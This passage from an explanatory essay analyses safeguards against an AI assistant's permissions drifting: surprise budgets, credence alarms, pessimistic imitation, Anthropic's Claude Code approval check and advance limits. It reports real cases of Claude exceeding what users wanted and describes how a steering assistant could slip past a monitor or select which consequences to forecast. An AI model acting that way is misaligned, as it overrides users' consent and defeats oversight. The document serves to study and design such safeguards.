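Slow changes in what people expect, like the change in Americans' answers about police webcams, cannot loosen a rule that does not depend on current expectations. The simplest such rule applies the step test to the user's original beliefs for as long as the assistant operates.

### Fixed original beliefs

Under this rule the assistant may take action $a$ in situation $x$ if and only if $P_0(a \mid x) \ge \varepsilon$. The set of permitted actions is fixed, so the assistant cannot widen it. The household's payment limit, for instance, stays at 120 dollars, which is the original expectation of 100 dollars plus one tolerance of 20 dollars. The guarantee holds whatever the assistant's motives, but someone must record the user's beliefs before the assistant starts, including beliefs about situations that may not arise for years.

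This rule never allows the drastic act, though modest risks can still add up. Its larger drawback is that it doesn't adapt, so the assistant has to keep asking about changes the user would welcome, such as cheaper insurance.

A designer could limit the drift by updating the recorded beliefs only once a year. If the assistant makes 100 payments a year, always at the limit, the expectation can rise by at most 20 dollars per review, and the limit would be at most 320 dollars after ten years. With continuous updating, the limit would reach 2,120 dollars for a user who gives each new payment a weight of 0.1. But annual reviews would not protect the household's savings. If the assistant makes two borderline investments in the first year, the user would have a credence of 0.45 that it is bold by the time of the review, and the updated record would allow the drastic act. The review therefore has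 to establish what the user will allow as well as what they now expect.

### A budget for total surprise

A designer can instead limit total surprisal, by adding up the surprisal of every action since the start and forbidding any action that would take the sum above a budget $B$. By the chain rule, the probabilities of the steps multiply to the original probability of the whole path, so every permitted path satisfies

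$$P_0(\text{path}) \ge e^{-B},$$

however many steps it has. Data privacy offers a precedent. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) describes a filter that adds up the privacy lost with each answer drawn from a database and halts once the total exceeds a preset limit. The filter remains valid when each question depends on the earlier answers. An assistant's budget needs the same property, because each action depends on what came before.

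Any path that contains the drastic act originally had a probability of at most 0.009, which is at least 4.71 nats, so a budget of 4.5 nats excludes the act in every order.

Unfortunately, the budget soon excludes everything else too. Even a user who is certain that the assistant is cautious assigns only a 0.9 probability to it leaving the money in savings, so each decision to leave it there adds about 0.105 nats. An assistant that only ever did this would run out of budget at its 43rd decision. Choosing one of ten equally suitable moments to pay a bill adds 2.3 nats, so the budget would cover only one bill.

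The designer therefore has to subtract routine surprisal, which is what even someone who knew the assistant's strategy $s$ would have felt. The rule then limits only the excess:

$$\sum_t \Big[-\log P_t(a_t \mid x_t) + \log s(a_t \mid x_t)\Big] = \log\frac{s(\text{path})}{P_0(\text{path})} \le B.$$

Here $s(\text{path})$ is the product of the probabilities that the strategy gave to each action. The payment times now add nothing to the excess, because a person who knew the strategy could not predict them any better than the user could. A cautious assistant's excess never rises above 0.01 nats, even after a lifetime of decisions. The KL budgets in the experiment with the silent teacher limited the average of this excess.

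Subtraction also changes the guarantee. A long path may now have a tiny original probability, but the assistant cannot make any outcome more than $e^B$ times as likely as the user originally thought it was. A quantilizer that samples once from the best fraction $e^{-B}$ of whole paths has the same guarantee, so a budget of 2.3 nats, which allows a factor of ten, again limits the probability of the drastic act to 0.09.

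To apply the rule, the designer must know how likely the assistant actually is to take each action. A language model supplies a probability for each token, but an action such as "invests in the fund" can be carried out through many different wordings and sequences of clicks, so its probability is harder to work out.

The budget has a more basic limitation. A strategy can cause at most $\log(1/w)$ of extra surprise, where $w$ is the user's original credence in it, so a budget of $B$ never stops a strategy whose original credence is at least $e^{-B}$. The bold strategy has a credence of 0.01 and can cause at most 4.61 nats of extra surprise. A budget of 5 nats therefore never stops it, while a budget of 4.5 nats stops it at the drastic act, or at a fourth borderline act if that comes first.

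The budget therefore has to be smaller than $\log(1/w)$ for the most credible strategy the user wants to exclude. A user who started with a 10% fear that the assistant would be bold would need a budget below 2.3 nats. That budget would also exclude any welcome strategy with an equally low credence, including the one that finds cheaper insurance. The designer can't simply renew the budget when it runs out, because the increases it allows multiply. Three yearly budgets of 2.3 nats allow a thousandfold increase in the probability of an outcome.

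### An alarm on growing credence

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of $s(\text{path})$ to $P_0(\text{path})$ is also the factor by which the user's credence in $s$ has grown:

$$M_t(s) = \frac{w_t(s)}{w_0(s)}.$$

A designer can therefore calculate this ratio for each strategy the user worries about without knowing the assistant's real strategy. When any ratio reaches a preset threshold, the assistant stops and consults the user. For the bold strategy, the ratio starts at 1 and rises to 8.3 after one borderline act and 45 after two, so a threshold of 20 stops the assistant before the drastic act.

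The level of 20 comes from a theorem about fair bets. A coherent user expects no drift in their own credences, so by the user's original beliefs the ratio is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) calls it well known that a Bayesian's credences form a martingale when the observer averages over the original beliefs.

In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) treat such a ratio as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds. The gambler may get rich, but probably won't. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, makes this exact:

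$$P_0\big(M_t(s) \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\big) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Ville's inequality makes this bound hold over the whole run, so the household can check the alarm after each action for as long as it likes. Ordinary significance tests lose their stated error rate when researchers keep checking the data and stop when the result suits them.

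If the assistant faces only borderline decisions, the actual chance of an alarm is 2.2%, which is the probability the user initially gave to ever reaching a credence of 0.45. The ratio jumps straight from 8.3 to 45, past the alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$, and Ramdas and colleagues identify such overshooting as the main reason the inequality is loose. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) accounts for this slack exactly. A designer who commits to a fixed number of decisions can set the threshold below $1/\alpha$, but the error rate may exceed $\alpha$ if monitoring continues beyond that number.

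Not all of these are false alarms. Bold assistants account for 45% of them, though they are only 1% of the assistants the user had in mind.

The alarm cannot sound if $\alpha$ is below the user's original credence in the strategy. No credence exceeds 1, so the ratio never exceeds $1/w_0(s)$, which is 100 for the bold strategy. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the alarm would require a ratio of 200. A user who started with a credence of 10% would get no warning even from the alarm set at 20, because their ratio cannot exceed 10.

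Ville's inequality also says nothing about an assistant that steers. It limits how often the alarm disturbs a user whose assistant behaves as the original beliefs predict, and an assistant that chooses its actions to shape those beliefs does not behave that way. Only a cruder bound holds for every assistant. As long as no strategy's credence has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$, no action's predictive probability has either:

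$$P_t(a \mid x) < \frac{P_0(a \mid x)}{\alpha}.$$

With the alarm at 20, the drastic act could rise from 0.009 to nearly 0.18 without triggering it, which is enough to pass a step test with a threshold of 0.1. The household avoids this only because its two borderline acts push the ratio past 20 in one jump. An alarm at 11 would prevent this whatever the intermediate acts were, since 0.009 × 11 is just under 0.1, but the limit on needless alarms would rise from 5% to about 9%.

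Watching more strategies produces more needless alarms. Ramdas and colleagues point out that an average of such ratios, with weights chosen in advance, obeys the same inequality, so setting a single alarm on that average keeps the rate of needless alarms at $\alpha$. The weights can't be the user's own credences, because every gain in one strategy's credence is a loss in another's, so the average would always be exactly 1.

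Engineers already use such alarms on AI agents, though to detect failure rather than growing boldness. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) start with a verifier, a program that scores each step of an agent's work. They track how many times more probable the scores would be in a failed run than in a successful one. They have to estimate this ratio, so they use examples of successful runs to set the alarm level. For a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence, they need at least 59 examples, and with fewer the alarm never sounds. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms and caught failures better than the alternatives they tried. They also warn that a low false-alarm rate is not enough, since an alarm that never sounds has a rate of zero.

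How much such an alarm catches depends mostly on the scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a simpler alarm that sounds when the score drops below a fixed level. False alarms mostly stayed within their limits. With a verifier trained for the task, the alarms caught nearly all harmful outputs, but with a general safety classifier on conversations designed to provoke harm, they caught fewer than 80%. On mathematics problems, E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions, but the simpler alarm caught them much earlier, after about half the steps.

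Schirmer and colleagues also tried using surprise as the signal, replacing the verifier's score with the probability that the model had given to the least likely token in each step. When they allowed false alarms in about 30% of correct solutions, the verifier's score caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while surprise caught around 50%. They measured the model's surprise rather than a user's, so the result doesn't apply directly to user expectations. But it suggests that a designer who can get a judgment of the work itself shouldn't rely on surprise alone.

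### Acting only as every credible strategy would

So far the user has been predicting the assistant. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an assistant that predicts a person, whom they call the demonstrator, and tries to act as that person would. In the household example, the strategies become hypotheses about how the user would handle the money, and the assistant now holds the credences. Suppose it again starts with credence 0.99 that the user would be cautious and 0.01 that they would be bold.

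The assistant ranks the strategies by credence and keeps a top set of those it takes seriously. A strategy belongs to the set if its credence is at least $\alpha$ times the combined credence of itself and every strategy ranked above it. The assistant then takes each action with the lowest probability that any strategy in the set gives it:

$$q_t(a \mid x) = \min_{s \,\in\, \text{top set}} s(a \mid x).$$

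Wherever the strategies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the assistant asks the user to choose the action.

At $\alpha = 0.005$, both strategies start in the household's set. In a borderline decision, the assistant invests with probability 0.1, leaves the money in savings with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.8. It never takes the drastic act on its own, because the cautious strategy gives that act a probability of zero.

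The assistant's credences change only when the user has chosen the action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda build this into their version of Bayes' rule, which multiplies together the probabilities of the demonstrator's choices and skips the assistant's own, however many there are. In the household example, if the assistant counted its own acts as evidence about the user, five borderline acts in a row would reduce its credence in the cautious strategy to 0.0017. That is below the 0.005 threshold, so the cautious strategy would leave the set, and the assistant would then take the drastic act with probability 0.9.

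The main guarantee concerns the top set. If the assistant's original credence in the user's true strategy is $w$, then

$$P(\text{the true strategy is in the top set at all times}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) restates a result that shows why. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a Bayesian's credence in the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its original value, $w$. The proof applies the same reasoning about fair bets to the reciprocal of the credence. Taking $\delta = \alpha/w$ keeps the credence at $\alpha$ or above with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. Since all the credences sum to 1, that is enough for a place in the set.

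As long as the true strategy is among those the assistant is considering, the assistant is never more likely than the user to choose a given action on its own. For a cautious user, the theorem gives at least a 99.5% chance that this protection lasts forever. If the household faces only borderline decisions, the actual chance of losing it is about one in 66,000.

The rule also fixes the weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in limiting KL divergence from an ordinary Bayesian imitator. They prove that, as long as the trusted person's strategy stays in the top set, any system whose KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is within a given limit is also within that limit of the person. Such a system therefore cannot take an action the person would never take, even after an unprecedented event.

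Asking has a bound as well. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the assistant asks at step $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer, although they may never stop altogether. For two actions, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $w = 0.99$, the number on the right is about 580 million. A cautious user in the household would actually answer 1.25 requests on average before the bold strategy left the set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on $\alpha^{-3}$ unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

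Their simulation also did far better than the bound. An imitator learned to pass on restaurant preferences for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the person it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run. A client wanted a restaurant in roughly 12,300 steps per run, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps, and no client quit.

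The assumptions are harder to meet outside a simulation. The user's true strategy has to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic. They advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but the designer doesn't know $w$. Their strongest comparisons between imitator and demonstrator also require people to react to an action the same way whether the assistant or the user chose it. A user who becomes bolder after watching the assistant invest, but wouldn't after investing themselves, breaks that condition. Nobody has a practical way to run the rule at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that combining several models might approximate the top set, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

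A badly chosen $\alpha$ can lead the assistant to misjudge users who are not cautious. If the household's user is bold, there is about an 11% chance that a few early acts of restraint will push the bold strategy out of the set. The assistant then treats the user as cautious and stops asking, so it never discovers the mistake. The family misses some investments as a result but does not lose its savings.

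Bengio and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and reward in a game where an agent repeatedly picked one of ten options. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Their guardrail blocked an option if the probability of an explosion was too high under any theory in the top set. With a very small $\alpha$, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories.

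Another guardrail in the same experiment used the true probabilities to block any option with more than a 10% risk. The agent still died often because the guardrail didn't limit the risk over the whole path, and 25 actions at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

### Letting only the user's words widen permission

An assistant can also keep prediction and permission apart by treating only what the user says as permission. Anthropic does this in the automatic check that decides whether Claude Code may act without asking. The check is a language model whose instructions include the rule that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's opinion about what the user has implicitly approved doesn't affect the decision.

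The check requires the agent to interpret requests narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize it to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. Under this rule, the household's assistant would have needed the user's approval for the borderline investments. If it had made them without approval, they would not have helped authorize the drastic act, however strongly the user had come to expect it.

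Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the person wanted. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that someone noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated earlier consent as covering more than it did. For instance, the user had asked for a code change to be tidied up without mentioning that this might overwrite the project's history, or had approved something similar earlier in the session. Drift can therefore return when consent is interpreted too broadly. If a yes to a modest investment in March counts as a yes to a larger one in April, the assistant's permissions grow almost as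 they did under the step test, except that each increase now starts from something the user said.

Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good. The check has two stages. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, about twenty times as many as the full check. A blocked agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it must stop and ask a person. That helps only if the person reads the request, and people who get many requests approve nearly all of them.

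### Permissions agreed in advance

Settling permissions before the assistant starts can reduce the number of requests. Claude Code's users can write standing rules and list the outside services they trust. When a user turns on the automatic check, Anthropic keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but drops those that would let the agent run anything. The agent may also edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review the edits in the project's version history.

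A household could do something similar. Its assistant might move money freely between the family's own accounts, where mistakes are easy to reverse, and invest up to 500 dollars at a time. It would need new approval for anything larger. The user sets these terms as permissions rather than forecasts, before the assistant's conduct can change what seems normal.

A limit on each investment has the same weakness as the step test, since twenty investments of 500 dollars add up to 10,000 dollars. A limit of 2,000 dollars on the total at risk stops the assistant after four investments. This limit works as a whole-path test that the user can understand, and it doesn't require estimating anyone's credences.

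The drawback is that nobody can foresee every case, and Anthropic acknowledges that any list of dangerous permissions will be incomplete. Limits also need revising as a family's income and plans change, and the revisions can drift. A user who raises the total by 20% at each yearly review will have multiplied it by about six after ten years. Showing the original limit beside the current one at every review would at least make the change visible.

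### Showing where a path leads

People can judge a step better if they know what it leads to. Anthropic's check treats a chain of linked commands as a single action and evaluates its real-world effect. Claude Code users also reject whole plans far more often than single steps, though partly because of taste.

The household's assistant could give such a view before its first borderline investment. If each one takes 2% of the savings, the user should see that twenty would put 40% at risk, and that two would be enough for the speculative fund to pass the step test. The user's original beliefs already imply this, but few people would work it out for themselves.

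A designer could also list every action that passes the test now but would have failed it on the first day. After two borderline acts, the household's list would have one entry, the transfer of most of the savings into the fund. The user could then strike it out, even if they had come to expect it.

An assistant that writes its own forecasts can choose which consequences to mention, so a separate program should calculate the consequences from the accounts and the rule. Long forecasts are also uncertain, and a user who receives one before every small payment will soon stop reading them. It is probably best to show a forecast only when an action would add something new to the list.

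### Conditions for a bound

A household might combine these methods by setting a limit on the total at risk, requiring explicit approval for anything beyond it, and holding the next review early if a credence alarm goes off. Even then, each bound holds only under its own conditions.

| Method | What it bounds | Conditions | The drastic act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed original beliefs | The set of permitted actions never changes | Someone recorded the beliefs beforehand, for every situation that arises | Always fails |
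| Surprise budget $B$, with routine surprisal subtracted | No outcome becomes more than $e^B$ times as likely as the user first thought | The designer knows the assistant's action probabilities and never renews the budget | Has a probability of at most 0.09 if $B$ is 2.3 nats |
| Credence alarm at $1/\alpha$ | No action's predictive probability grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$ before an alarm | The alarm covers every strategy, the credences are accurate, and the assistant stops when it sounds | Comes after the alarm at 20, and can't pass before an alarm at 11 |
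| Pessimistic imitator | The assistant never chooses an act on its own more often than the user would | The user's strategy is among the hypotheses, $\alpha$ is far below its original credence, and only the user's choices count as evidence | Never happens without asking, with a probability of at least 99.5% for a cautious user |
| Only the user's words widen permission | The assistant's conduct never authorizes anything | The check reads consent no more broadly than the user meant it | Needs an explicit yes |
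| Advance permission with a limit on the total | The total at risk stays below the limit | The assistant's records are complete and the user doesn't keep raising the limit | Exceeds the limit |
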